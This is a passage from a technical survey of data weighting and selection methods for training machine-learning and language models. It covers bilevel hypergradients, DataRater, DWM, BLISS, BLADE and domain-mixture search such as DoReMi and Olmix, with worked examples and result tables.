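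In *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) compare warm starts with cold starts, which retrain the model from the same initial parameters after each outer update. For quadratic losses, a cold start reaches the minimum nearest to the initial parameters. They prove that if several outer settings are equally good, cold starts with exact hypergradients lead to the one nearest to where the outer loop began. The theorem does not cover data weights, which multiply the loss and so make it non-quadratic. If something similar held for them, an outer loop that began with equal weights would find the most even of the best weightings.

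A warm start behaves differently because the model carries over what it learned under earlier settings. Vicol and colleagues showed this with dataset distillation, in which the outer loop learns the training examples themselves. A linear classifier had to recognise 10,000 MNIST digits after training on only one or ten learned images with learned labels.

| Method | One learned image | Ten learned images |
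|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 30.7% | 89.1% |
| Warm start | 90.8% | 97.5% |
| New model trained on the final warm-start images | 12.9% | 17.1% |

In the warm-started run, the image and its label kept changing, and the model retained something from each version. The new model was trained only on the last version, and a model cannot learn ten digits from one fixed image. The same happened when the outer loop learned how to transform 50 training images. Validation accuracy was 92.8% with a warm start, 84.9% with a cold start and about 9% after retraining. The warm-started model had absorbed information about the validation set through the sequence of outer updates, so its score can overstate how well it will do on new data.

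Neither experiment learned data weights, which have less freedom because they only rebalance existing examples. But the two-source run ended the same way, with a good model and bad weights, even though its training loss has only one minimum. Retraining does not always hurt. Vicol and colleagues cite earlier work in which retrained models beat jointly trained ones, possibly because the outer loop in that work tuned penalties and noise levels instead of training images.

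A developer who wants only the trained model can treat the changing weights as a training schedule and judge the model on a test set. To find out whether the weights can be reused, for example on a larger model, the developer has to train a new model with them, as Pan and colleagues did with ScaleBiO.

Non-unique solutions also leave the Hessian without an inverse. Keeping $K$ terms of the Neumann series with step size $\eta$ avoids this problem. It roughly amounts to adding $1/(\eta K)$ to every curvature, so the result mostly ignores the flat directions. Vicol and colleagues tested the effect of this approximation by learning 13 training points so that a model would fit a single target point. Short and long series all led to a good fit, but the learned points differed. When many weightings give the same validation loss, the approximation may likewise determine which one the outer loop finds,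 so the learned weights do not necessarily measure how valuable each source is.

### Importance weights that fade

Even good weights may have little effect on a network that can fit all its training data. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs using 10,000 images, with relative class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, most weighted models were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. Models with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, while models that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. The 82% figure compares majority votes over nine runs, which are less noisy than single runs, but the agreement is still too high for the weights to have had much effect.

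The explanation comes from theory for linear networks. Suppose a classifier gets every training example right, and let $m_i > 0$ be its margin on example $i$, a measure of how clearly it does so. Training can still lower the loss by scaling up the outputs by a factor $s$. The weighted loss on the example then shrinks roughly as

$$w_i\,e^{-s m_i} = e^{-s\left(m_i - (\ln w_i)/s\right)}.$$

A weight therefore acts like a change of $(\ln w_i)/s$ in the margin. For a weight of 256, this is 0.55 at a scale of 10 but only 0.0055 at a scale of 1,000. Eventually, the boundary between classes depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) analyze this fading formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* and extend the analysis to weights that the model learns during training. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance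 Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found a strong early effect that later disappeared.

The two-source example avoids this problem because its one parameter cannot fit both sources. A model that could recognise the source of each input and predict 0 for A and 10 for B would fit both perfectly under any positive weights. Every training gradient would be zero at that solution, so the hypergradient would also be zero and would give the outer loop no direction in which to adjust the weights.

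This matters less for most language-model training, which stops long before the weights lose their effect. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, the predictions under extreme weights took more than 100 passes over the data to stabilise, while fine-tuning usually lasts three or four. Pretraining is even further from fitting all its data, because nobody can predict the next word of a new text with certainty. The risk is greatest when a large model is trained for many passes over a small fine-tuning set.

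In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, a penalty on large parameters restored part of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. The penalty is an awkward remedy because, as *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) points out, it makes the effect of the weights depend on settings unrelated to them. In the same experiments, removing examples from a class did change the final predictions. When data sources are large, it is therefore safer to draw different examples in the learned proportions than to multiply the losses on a fixed set by the weights.

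### Selecting a solution before differentiating

In *Select-then-differentiate*, Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2026) handle non-unique solutions by choosing, from all the models that minimise the training loss, the one with the lowest validation loss. They prove that, even when the minima form a continuous surface, the hypergradient exists if the chosen model is unique and the training loss curves upwards in every direction leading off the surface. If two models tie for the lowest validation loss, a small change in the data weights can switch the choice between them, and the outer objective can have a kink there.

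Their method, HG-MS, trains several copies of the model and computes the hypergradient from the copy with the lowest validation loss. Its convergence guarantee is only of theoretical interest because the bound on the number of calculations is so large. If the minima form a $k$-dimensional surface, the bound for reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ grows as $\varepsilon^{-42-8k}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For $k = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this term is $10^{50}$. The version for large language models trains each copy for only one step, so it searches only among models close to the current one.

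Masiha and colleagues adapted the two GPT-2 tasks that Pan and colleagues had used to test whether a method recovers known weights. In the first, the best weights are 1 for the clean source and 0 for the other source, which is nine times larger and has full stops as answers. In the second, they are nominally 0.6 for Chinese and 0.4 for English.

| Method | Weight on clean data | Test loss | Weight on Chinese | Test loss |
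|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.500 | 2.610 | 0.500 | 2.407 |
| ScaleBiO | 0.922 | 2.443 | 0.623 | 2.371 |
| One copy | 0.930 | 2.454 | 0.540 | 2.307 |
| HG-MS | 0.962 | 2.437 | 0.514 | 2.298 |

On the first task, HG-MS came closest to the known weights and had the lowest loss, though the three learned methods were within 0.02 of each other. On the second, it again had the lowest loss, but its weights were nearly equal. A change from 0.500 to 0.514 can hardly explain a loss 0.109 below that of equal weights. Differences in training are a more likely cause, because each learned method had its own tuned step sizes and HG-MS also selected its model on validation loss. ScaleBiO came closest to 0.6 but did worse on the test.

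Masiha and colleagues also fine-tuned larger models on ten sources, as Pan and colleagues had done. The weights collapsed in most of these runs. The table shows some results for Qwen-2-7B on GSM8K.

| Method | Hours of reweighting | Largest weight | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleBiO | 3 | Magicoder, 0.848 | 66.2% |
| ScaleBiO | 9 | MathInstruct, 0.996 | 75.7% |
| ScaleBiO | 15 | Magicoder, 0.980 | 70.7% |
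| One copy | 9 | MathInstruct, 0.996 | 68.5% |
| HG-MS, four copies | 3 | MathInstruct, 0.993 | 68.6% |
| HG-MS, four copies | 9 | DART-Math, 0.940 | 82.0% |
| HG-MS, four copies | 15 | DART-Math, 0.828 | 82.0% |
| HG-MS, eight copies | 9 | DART-Math, 0.760 | 66.2% |

The source with the largest weight changed with the length of the run, and ScaleBiO twice gave the largest weight to Magicoder, a source of programming exercises, for a mathematics test. After nine hours, ScaleBiO and the one-copy method had almost identical weights, yet their final models differed by 7.3 points, so the 6.3-point lead of HG-MS over ScaleBiO is weak evidence that HG-MS found better weights. The two four-copy runs that scored 82.0%, and a third after 21 hours, gave DART-Math the largest weight, which suggests that it is a good source. But the eight-copy run also gave it the largest weight and tied for the lowest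 score in the table.

Pan and colleagues had used ScaleBiO with the same model and the same ten sources, but their largest weight was only 0.132. The two implementations used different settings, including how they trained the model, so the concentration of the weights seems to depend heavily on such choices. Accuracy was still similar, at 74.1% and 75.7%. Collapse is less damaging for sources than for examples, because a single source can still contain many examples. DART-Math, for instance, has 591,000.

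The better evidence for training several copies comes from a smaller test with repeated runs. Masiha and colleagues learned weights for 5,000 MNIST images, some with wrong labels, using 500 clean images for validation. Over five runs with 40% of the labels corrupted, eight copies reached 87.0% test accuracy, while the one-copy method reached 81.2% with the same computing time. At 80% corruption, the scores were 66.1% and 64.5%, a difference within the uncertainty.

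### Detecting and preventing collapse

The entropy of the weights, $-\sum_i w_i \ln w_i$, is a simple check for excessive sparsity. Raising $e$ to this power gives the effective number of examples in use. The entropy is 9.0 for 8,000 equal weights and 6.7 if only 800 of them share the weight equally. Ivanova and Ablin report 0.9 as the entropy of perfect weights in their MNIST test, but that is a mistake, since it would correspond to only two or three images. Some decline is healthy when much of the data is bad, but a fall to a handful of examples is almost always a problem.

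Entropy cannot detect data weights that are spread out but wrong. Training a new model with the current data weights and comparing it with the jointly trained one is a more reliable check, and a small model or a short run may be enough. Saving the data weights throughout the run and retraining with several saved versions also helps, because the best ones may come well before the end.

If the weights collapse, the first thing to try is a smaller outer step size, or more training steps between outer updates. Repeating the run with a tenth of the outer step size shows whether the final weights depend on the step size.

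Restarting the model occasionally removes the influence of earlier data weights on its parameters, so the current weights have to work for a fresh model. Driss et al. and Calian et al. both do this. Averaging hypergradients over several models, as DataRater does, reduces noise and stops the weights from fitting the peculiarities of one model, but it does not replace slower outer steps. In the two-source example, eight frozen models with an average $\theta$ of 5 would move all the weight to source A as fast as a single model with $\theta = 5$.

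## Scoring individual documents for pretraining

A pretraining corpus can hold billions of documents, too many to learn a separate weight for each. A developer can instead train a scorer on part of the corpus and use it to filter the rest. Calian and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with DataRater.

### Training a scorer

DataRater's scorer has 50 million parameters and is the same kind of network as a language model, except that it reads text in both directions. It trains alongside eight 400-million-parameter language models. At each outer update, every language model trains for two steps on weighted batches of 128 texts, and the outer loop then measures that model's loss on 128 held-out texts. A separate Adam optimiser turns each model's hypergradient into an update for the scorer, whose parameters change by the average of the eight updates.

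Calian and colleagues found that inner models with 400 million parameters gave better scorers than those with 150 million, and that scoring whole texts worked better than weighting single tokens or whole domains.

The held-out texts come from the same corpus as the training texts, so the outer objective is to learn that corpus quickly. Dropping garbled pages helps by leaving more training steps for useful text. In one test, Calian and colleagues replaced varying fractions of the tokens with random ones, and the scorer learned to give noisier texts less weight.

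On the Pile, the scorer gave low scores to text with scanning errors, wrong character encodings, long stretches of white space and tables of numbers. It also gave low scores to non-English text, which makes up less than 3% of that corpus. Scoring non-English text low fits the objective, but it doesn't suit a developer who wants a multilingual model.

### From scores to a filtered corpus

DataRater uses softmax weights only while the scorer is learning. To build a training set, it discards the lowest-scored text and gives the rest equal weight. Filling a batch of $N$ texts at a discard rate of $\rho$ takes $N/(1-\rho)$ candidates, or four for each text kept when $\rho$ is 75%. (The printed formula, $N\rho/(1-\rho)$, counts only the extra candidates.)

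Many machines can filter a large corpus in parallel if each text gets its own decision. Suppose a text scores higher than a fraction $p$ of the corpus, and the filter would keep the best $K$ texts in a batch of $B$. The text survives if fewer than $K$ of the others beat it, which has probability

$$P_{\text{keep}} = \sum_{s=0}^{K-1} \binom{B-1}{s}(1-p)^s\,p^{B-1-s}.$$

The published version of the formula omits the binomial coefficient. If the filter keeps one text in four, a text at the 90th percentile is kept with probability $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$, and a median text with probability 0.125. Larger batches make the cutoff sharper.

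A filter that ranks texts correctly can still discard too many. In the two-source example, suppose the corpus has equal amounts of A and B, and the scorer ranks all of A above all of B:

| Discard rate | B's share of what remains | Trained $\theta$ | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 4.44 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 3.33 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The best rate is one-sixth, which leaves 60% A and 40% B. The developer cannot determine this rate from the scores alone and has to try several.

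Calian and colleagues tried rates of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%, training a 50-million-parameter language model at each and choosing the rate that gave the lowest validation loss. The best rate was 10% for C4, a collection of web pages already cleaned by hand-written rules, 50% for C4/noclean, a less filtered version, and 75% for the Pile. The same rates were best for models of up to a billion parameters. Estimated from parameter and token counts, the five trial runs together take about 1% of the computation of a billion-parameter run.

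### Results on three corpora

The table compares billion-parameter models trained for the same number of steps on unfiltered and filtered text. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage.

| Corpus | Loss on the same corpus | Loss on Wikipedia | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 2.08 → 2.03 | 2.35 → 2.24 | 41.5% → 46.2% |
| C4/noclean | 1.64 → 1.59 | 3.01 → 2.99 | 35.0% → 36.9% |
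| C4 | 2.64 → 2.63 | 2.95 → 2.97 | 50.3% → 50.8% |

Filtering improved 73 of 84 results across three corpora, four model sizes and seven measures. Counting from the rounded figures, it improved 26 of 28 results for the Pile, 25 for C4/noclean and 20 for C4, so most of the failures were on C4, where the text was already clean. The 84 results are not independent, since each trained model supplies seven of them.

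Filtering C4 slightly raised the Wikipedia loss of the two largest models, from 3.20 to 3.22 at 400 million parameters and from 2.95 to 2.97 at 1 billion. Both models' loss on C4 fell by about 0.01. The scorer worked as intended, since its objective covered C4 and not Wikipedia.

### How many runs repay the scorer

The largest net saving was 46.6%. A billion-parameter model trained on filtered text matched the final result of the unfiltered model with that much less computation, including the cost of scoring the text but not of training the scorer. Training the scorer takes about 58.4% of the computation of one billion-parameter run. If each later run takes $c$ times as much computation as that run and saves a fraction $s$, the number of runs needed to repay the scorer is

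$$n = \frac{0.584}{c\,s}.$$

For billion-parameter models at the best saving, 46.6%, $n$ is 1.25, so it takes two runs to recover the compute used for the scorer. A developer who trains only one such model uses about 12% more compute than without the filter. Recovering the scorer's compute takes three runs if the saving is 20% and six if it is 10%. A single run could be enough if the model were somewhat larger and the saving stayed at 46.6%, but Calian and colleagues did not test models above a billion parameters. For some measures on C4, the filtered model never caught up with the unfiltered one, so there was no saving.

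The calculation leaves out failed attempts, and each new scorer adds another 58.4%. The calculation also assumes plenty of text is available. A billion-parameter model in these experiments trains on about 25 billion tokens, so a full run that discards 75% of its text must start with about 100 billion.

### Changing the weights during training

DataRater gives a text the same score throughout training. The Data Weighting Model (DWM), from *LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization*, keeps every text and adjusts the weights as the language model learns. Its scorer has 370 million parameters and an extra attention layer that compares eight texts at a time, so a text's weight can depend on the others in its group.

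Training has five stages. In the first, the language model trains with equal weights on all documents. Before each later stage, the outer loop holds the language model fixed and updates the scorer by differentiating through one training step. The scorer then stays fixed while the language model trains. The validation set is LAMBADA, a collection of passages whose last word is predictable only from the wider context. The training text is 30 billion tokens from SlimPajama, a cleaned, deduplicated dataset.

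On nine question-answering tests, the average accuracy of a 370-million-parameter model rose from 44.0% with equal weights to 45.0% with learned ones. About four-fifths of that gain came from BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 52.7% to 59.9%. On the other eight tests, the average rose by only 0.2 points.

In later stages, the scorer rated text that needs expert knowledge more highly and gave less weight to good writing style. But using the last stage's scorer for the whole run gave 44.5%, so adapting the weights added only half a point. The gains in this small model are weak evidence that the weights need to change during training.

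### Rescoring the corpus between rounds

*BLISS* (Hao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) chooses new text for each round of training. In addition to the target language model, it trains a small proxy model and a scorer of about the same size, each with 160 million parameters when the target has a billion. The proxy trains on the weighted text in place of the target, and a penalty keeps its predictions close to the target's. The outer loop uses implicit differentiation on the proxy and approximates the inverse-Hessian-vector product with three gradient steps.

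Hao and colleagues divided C4 into five parts. In the first round, the target trained on random text. In each later round, the scorer learned from a 0.1% sample of a new part, with LAMBADA as the validation set, and then scored the whole part. The target trained for 10,000 steps on the highest-scoring 20%.

After 25 billion tokens, the billion-parameter model averaged 47.9% on the nine tests with BLISS, compared with 46.4% with random selection and 47.5% with MATES. MATES measures how one training step on a sample document changes the validation loss, then trains a small model to predict this effect for other documents. BLISS reached the final accuracy of MATES 1.7 times as fast. However, the standard errors reported for the individual tests imply a standard error of about 0.45 points for each average, so BLISS's final lead of 0.4 points over MATES is uncertain.

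The whole procedure took 11% more computation than training on random text. Most of the extra computation went into running the scorer over the corpus, while the bilevel optimisation used only about 1% of the total, so a small scorer is attractive even when there is enough compute to train a larger one.

It is less clear how much the two-level structure contributes. In a shorter experiment with a 410-million-parameter target, Hao and colleagues replaced it with simultaneous updates of the scorer and the proxy. Average accuracy fell from 44.7% to 44.2%, but BoolQ accounts for nearly all of the difference. Removing the penalty that ties the proxy to the target lowered average accuracy more, by 1.4 points.

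### Selecting tokens instead of documents

*BLADE* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the penalty method to individual tokens while continuing to train an existing language model. Every 1,000 steps, BLADE copies the model and trains the copy for 300 steps on both the validation data and the selected training text. A token's score is its loss under the main model minus its loss under the copy. The main model learns to predict only the highest-scoring 60% of tokens in each batch, but the others stay in its input as context.

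With a large penalty $\lambda$, this difference in losses is proportional to the implicit hypergradient. Wang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 because large values made training unstable, but in the earlier two-parameter example, that value gave the hypergradient the wrong sign. Refreshing the copy keeps the two models close together but does not remove this bias, so BLADE may still favour tokens that help quickly. The convergence theorem does not cover this setting, because it requires $\lambda$ to grow with the length of the run.

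The main experiments used 5 billion tokens of mathematical web text. The validation set consisted of worked mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy on nine tests, mostly in mathematics. RHO-1 scores tokens similarly but uses a fixed reference model.

| Training text | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 2, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5 billion tokens | 16.7% | 33.8% | 43.7% |
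| Random 3 billion | 14.7% | 32.3% | 42.8% |
| MATES | 17.7% | 33.4% | Not tested |
| RHO-1 | 25.7% | 41.1% | 52.5% |
| BLADE | 29.7% | 43.8% | 54.4% |

These gains are much larger than those of DWM and BLISS, probably because the validation set closely resembles the tests. BLADE's lead over RHO-1 suggests that refreshing the reference helps. Wang and colleagues found that the scores from RHO-1's fixed reference became less informative as the main model improved. BLADE took 494 minutes on TinyLlama, while training on all the text took 315.

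BLADE's copies train on validation data and training text for 1,500 steps during a 5,000-step run, but none of the baselines trains directly on the worked problems. This omission is important because Zhu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on trusted data often beat more complicated ways of using it, and the same might be true here.

BLADE also scored highest in a broader experiment that used general instruction examples for validation and a mixture of mathematical and general web text for training. It averaged 51.9% on eight tests, compared with 50.7% for RHO-1 and 49.7% for training on all the data. These scores are averaged over three runs, with standard deviations below 0.3 points, so the lead is unlikely to be chance.

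### How the validation set changes the selection

BLISS gained 1.5 points over random selection on C4, where DataRater achieved little. A likely reason is that their objectives differ. DataRater's models have to predict C4 as a whole, so discarding most of it would remove text they need to learn. BLISS selects data only to improve predictions on LAMBADA, so it can discard 80% of C4.

Direct comparisons show smaller effects. When DWM used held-out SlimPajama text for validation instead of LAMBADA, average accuracy fell from 45.0% to 44.6%. Hao and colleagues compared LAMBADA with three question-answering sets. LAMBADA gave the highest average, even though two of the other sets were also among the nine tests. Combining all four sets was worse than using LAMBADA alone.

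Giving each document a single score also forces a compromise when a model needs several abilities. *SkillRater* (2026), which extends DataRater to models that handle images and text, trains separate scorers for visual understanding, reading text in images, and science and mathematics.

### Comparison with hand-built filters

DataRater's own baselines are unfiltered versions of each corpus, but its results also allow a comparison with hand-written rules. C4 comes from the same kind of web text as C4/noclean, with more rules applied, such as removing lines that lack final punctuation. At a billion parameters, ordinary training on C4 gave 50.3% on HellaSwag, while training on C4/noclean with DataRater's filter gave 36.9%. The C4 model was also better on the other four question tests and on Wikipedia loss, so the simple rules were far more useful for these tests. This does not show that DataRater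 failed at its own objective, which was to predict C4/noclean rather than to do well on these tests.

DWM and BLISS were compared with stronger methods. DSIR selects text that resembles Wikipedia and books, and QuRating trains a scorer on quality judgements from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The table gives average accuracy on the nine tests.

| Selection | DWM experiment, 1.3 billion parameters | BLISS experiment, 1 billion parameters |
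|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| DSIR | 46.8% | 46.3% |
| QuRating | 48.3% | 46.9% |
| Bilevel method on unselected text | 47.7% | 47.9% |
| QuRating, then DWM | 49.7% | Not tested |

QuRating beat DWM in the first experiment and lost to BLISS in the second. The experiments used different corpora, so they do not establish whether DWM or BLISS is better. DWM worked best on text that QuRating had already selected, which suggests that learned weights can complement a quality filter. However, adding DWM to DSIR did not help, and the average stayed at 46.8%.

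None of the four methods was compared with the classifier filters that now serve as common baselines. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes one from DataComp-LM (DCLM), a benchmark for choosing training text. This filter trains a small classifier to distinguish instruction examples and highly rated Reddit explanations from random web pages, then keeps the pages that most resemble the first group. FineWeb-Edu instead trains a classifier on a language model's ratings of educational quality. In both cases, people choose what counts as good text, and neither method uses an outer loop to check that choice.

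In *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025), the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 1.4% and 2.0% over unfiltered web text. DWM and BLISS achieved gains of about the same size over random selection. Filters are also improving, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that its in-house classifier is 1.35 times as compute-efficient as DCLM's on general web text.

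In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) found that filtering with these classifiers improves downstream task performance without necessarily lowering the loss on the high-quality examples that define the filters. An outer loop that minimises that loss could therefore choose different text and do worse on the tasks, which is a further reason to test against these classifiers directly.

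### Transfer to larger models

A scorer is most valuable if a developer can train it with small models and use it for a large one. DataRater's scores, learned with 400-million-parameter models, still improved billion-parameter models. As model size increased from 50 million to a billion parameters, the reduction in validation loss from filtering the Pile shrank from 0.23 to 0.05, but the gain on HellaSwag grew from 0.5 to 4.7 points.

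DWM's scorer raised the average score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 46.2% to 47.7%, although the scorer had been trained with a 370-million-parameter model. BoolQ contributed almost nothing to the gain this time, so the result is more convincing than the one for the small model. Running the scorer added about 9% to the training computation, and this share would be smaller for a larger target model.

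Hao and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the text BLISS had selected for their billion-parameter model. After three rounds, it averaged 49.0%, compared with 47.6% for a model trained on text selected by MATES. After the first round, when both models had trained only on random text, the MATES model was 0.7 points ahead. Random variation is therefore large, but BLISS finished ahead despite starting behind.

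BLADE gives the clearest evidence that data selection can work less well when the scoring model is smaller than the model being trained. Wang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on tokens chosen with the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. Accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 32.3% for random tokens and 43.8% for tokens chosen with Llama 2 itself, so the transferred selection kept less than half of the gain. Wang and colleagues suggest that selection with TinyLlama removed tokens that were too hard for it but useful to Llama 2. Scores that mainly remove garbled text should transfer better, since such text is of little use to a model of any size.

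## Setting domain proportions for pretraining

Choosing a data mixture is the same bilevel problem with far fewer weights, usually a few dozen at most. So developers can search for good weights without differentiating through training, by training small proxy models on different mixtures and comparing the results.

A domain's proportion can be its share of the training examples or a weight on its loss. *FastMix* (Tan, Wu et al., 2026) shows that both give the same expected training loss, apart from a constant factor. Drawing code 30% of the time is equivalent, on average, to drawing every domain equally often and weighting the loss on code by 0.3. A method can therefore learn loss weights on a proxy and use them as sampling proportions for the large model.

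Some rules for setting domain proportions need no search. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* describes temperature sampling, which raises each domain's share of the text to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. For two domains with 90% and 10% of the text, $T = 1$ keeps those shares, $T = 2$ gives 75% and 25%, and a very large $T$ gives nearly equal shares. Multilingual models often use values between 1.43 and 3.33. The rule accounts for a domain's size but not its usefulness.

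### Adjusting the weights during a proxy run

DoReMi learns the proportions while a small model trains. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *AIOLI*, describe its procedure:

1. Train a small reference model with equal proportions.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy. At each step, compute the excess loss on each domain, which is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's, or zero if the proxy is already better.
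3. Multiply each domain's weight by $e^{\eta \times \text{excess}}$, rescale the weights to sum to one, and train the proxy on the reweighted loss.
4. Average the weights over the run and use the averages as the large model's proportions.

The weights and the proxy are opponents in a game. The weights move towards the domains where the proxy is furthest behind the reference, and the proxy then trains hardest on those domains:

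$$\min_\theta \max_w \sum_i w_i\big(\ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(\theta_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

DoReMi minimises the worst excess loss in any domain, and the developer does not have to choose a target. In the two-source example, the reference model ends at $\theta = 5$. Moving to the desired value of 4 would lower the loss on source A by 4.5 but raise the loss on source B by 5.5. DoReMi therefore stays at 5 and keeps equal weights.

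The same thing happens whenever the reference model is fully trained. It then has the lowest possible average loss under its own proportions, so no other model of the same kind can be better on every domain. DoReMi's gains must therefore come from training that stops before this point, as it normally does for language models.

DoGE does have a validation objective. It trains one proxy model and raises a domain's weight when that domain's training gradient aligns with the sum of the validation gradients of all domains. This applies one-step gradient alignment to whole domains and has the same short-horizon bias. Like DoReMi, DoGE averages the domain weights over the proxy run to get a fixed mixture. Replacing the summed validation gradient with the gradient on a chosen target set would make DoGE optimize the mixture for that target.

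### Fitting a predictor to many small runs

The second procedure treats training as a black box. *Olmix*, which the Allen Institute for AI released in February 2026 and had used in building Olmo 3, divides it into three steps. The developer trains many small proxies on different mixtures, fits a function that predicts the score from the mixture, and then finds the mixture with the best predicted score. RegMix, Data Mixing Laws and CLIMB follow the same outline with different choices:

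| Method | Domains | Proxy runs | Parameters per proxy | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegMix | 17 | 512 | 1 million | Decision trees |
| Data Mixing Laws | 7 | 20 | 70 to 410 million | Log-linear |
| CLIMB | 21 | 112 | 350 million | Decision trees |
| *Olmix* | 24 | At least 75 | 30 million | Log-linear, one per task |

RegMix draws its mixtures at random around the natural proportions, which match the domains' sizes. It then predicts the loss for many simulated mixtures and averages the best ones. CLIMB groups documents by meaning, then runs 64, 32 and 16 proxies in three successive rounds, with each later round concentrating on the region of mixtures that looked best in the previous one.

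The log-linear predictor for task $i$ is

$$\hat f_i(w) = c_i + \exp\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\,w_j\Big),$$

where $c_i$ is the part of the loss that no mixture can remove, and $A_{ij}$ describes how domain $j$ affects the task. A negative $A_{ij}$ means that more of domain $j$ tends to lower the loss. With $m$ domains, $m + 1$ runs are enough to fit it.

Suppose the two-source developer makes three proxy runs, with 20%, 50% and 80% of the data from B. The models end at $\theta = 2$, 5 and 8. Their losses are 2, 12.5 and 32 on source A, and 32, 12.5 and 2 on source B. Fitting the formula to each source gives

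$$\hat f_A = -10.25 + 8.11\,e^{2.06\,w_B}, \qquad \hat f_B = -10.25 + 8.11\,e^{2.06\,(1 - w_B)}.$$

(*Olmix* requires a positive $c_i$, but these artificial losses fit better without that limit.) The target data is 60% A and 40% B, so the developer minimises $0.6\hat f_A + 0.4\hat f_B$. The minimum is at $w_B = 0.402$, which trains the model to $\theta = 4.02$. The fit to three runs gives almost exactly the best mixture, although none of the runs used it.

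The method works here because each source has its own predictor. The target loss in the three runs is 2, 0.5 and 8, so it falls and then rises as B's share grows. A single log-linear curve can't fit this pattern because it can only rise or only fall. The best fit rises, so its minimum puts all the weight on A, which gives a target loss of 8. With more domains, a single log-linear function still always has its minimum where one domain gets all the weight. *Olmix* reports that separate predictors gave a slightly lower average loss in practice than one predictor of the average (0.765 compared with 0.774). Both versions had safeguards against extreme mixtures, which probably reduced the difference.

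Other predictors can show how domains interact. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* reanalyses RegMix's proxy runs using a model with a term for every pair of domains. Several domains that looked weak alone were useful in combination with others, especially web text. In a simulation, choosing the proxy mixtures to be as informative as possible recovered the ranking of mixtures with about 25% fewer runs than choosing them at random.

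### Which design choices matter

Earlier methods differed in proxy size, number of runs and predictor, so *Olmix* tests these choices one at a time. Most tests use web text divided into 24 topics and evaluate each mixture by training a billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. The score is the average loss, in bits per byte of text, on the correct answers to 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering, so a lower score is better.

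Proxies can be very small, but ones that are too small rank mixtures less reliably. The tests compare how proxies and billion-parameter models rank the same mixtures, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the orders are identical. It was 0.73 for proxies with a million parameters and about 0.9 for those with 15 million or more. The lower figure may not apply to RegMix, because its public code uses proxies closer to 15 million parameters than to the stated million.

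The number of runs needed grows linearly with the number of domains, rather than quadratically as some earlier work had assumed. About $3(m+1)$ runs were enough for $m$ domains, or 75 runs for 24 topics. The best predictor also depends on the number of runs. A power-law formula fitted best with 25 runs and the log-linear one from 75 runs onwards, while decision trees needed more than 118 runs to fit well. This may explain why each earlier paper reported that its own predictor was a good choice.

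The predictor is least reliable far from the mixtures it was fitted on, and searching for its minimum tends to find its errors. Comparing many mixtures also favours those that score well by luck. The final step in *Olmix* therefore adds a penalty for leaving the natural proportions $p^0$ and a limit on repetition:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \hat f_i(w) + \lambda\sum_j w_j \ln\frac{w_j}{p^0_j} \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_j \le \frac{k N_j}{R}.$$

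Here, $n$ is the number of tasks, $N_j$ is the number of tokens available in domain $j$, $R$ is the length of the training run in tokens, and $k$ is the number of times the model may see the same text. The penalty is zero at the natural proportions and grows as the mixture moves away from them. Compared with no penalty, $\lambda = 0.05$ gave a worse predicted score, but the billion-parameter model trained on the resulting mixture was better.

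The repetition limit matters because the most useful domains are often small. If a domain has 50 billion tokens and the training run uses a trillion, then $k = 4$ limits its share to 20%. In the tests, limiting only the final mixture gave a loss of 0.765. Limiting the proxy mixtures as well raised the loss to 0.786, probably because the predictor was then trained on too narrow a range of mixtures. Limiting only the proxy mixtures did not work, since the final mixture still repeated one domain five times. As $k$ rose, the mixture included more software-development text and less literature, so a good mixture for a short run may be a poor one for a long run.

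### Updating the mixture when the data changes

A corpus keeps changing while a model is in development. *Olmix* simulates five changes to a corpus that begins with 24 web topics: adding 15 programming languages, adding six other sources, cleaning up a collection of scientific documents, removing one source, and dividing the scientific documents into topics. The final corpus has 64 domains. Repeating the whole search after each change took 832 proxy runs.

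Mixture reuse keeps the relative proportions of the unchanged domains and treats them as a single domain in the next search. Suppose the old mixture is 25%, 25% and 50%, and a new domain is added. The search only has to set the new domain's share. If that share is 60%, the old domains split the other 40% in the same proportions as before, getting 10%, 10% and 20%.

| Method | Proxy runs | Improvement over natural proportions |
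|---|---|---|
| Full search after each change | 832 | 12.2% |
| Full search with fewer runs | 216 to 272 | 10.8% |
| Reusing old proportions | 216 | 11.6% |
| Reusing most old proportions | 272 | 12.0% |

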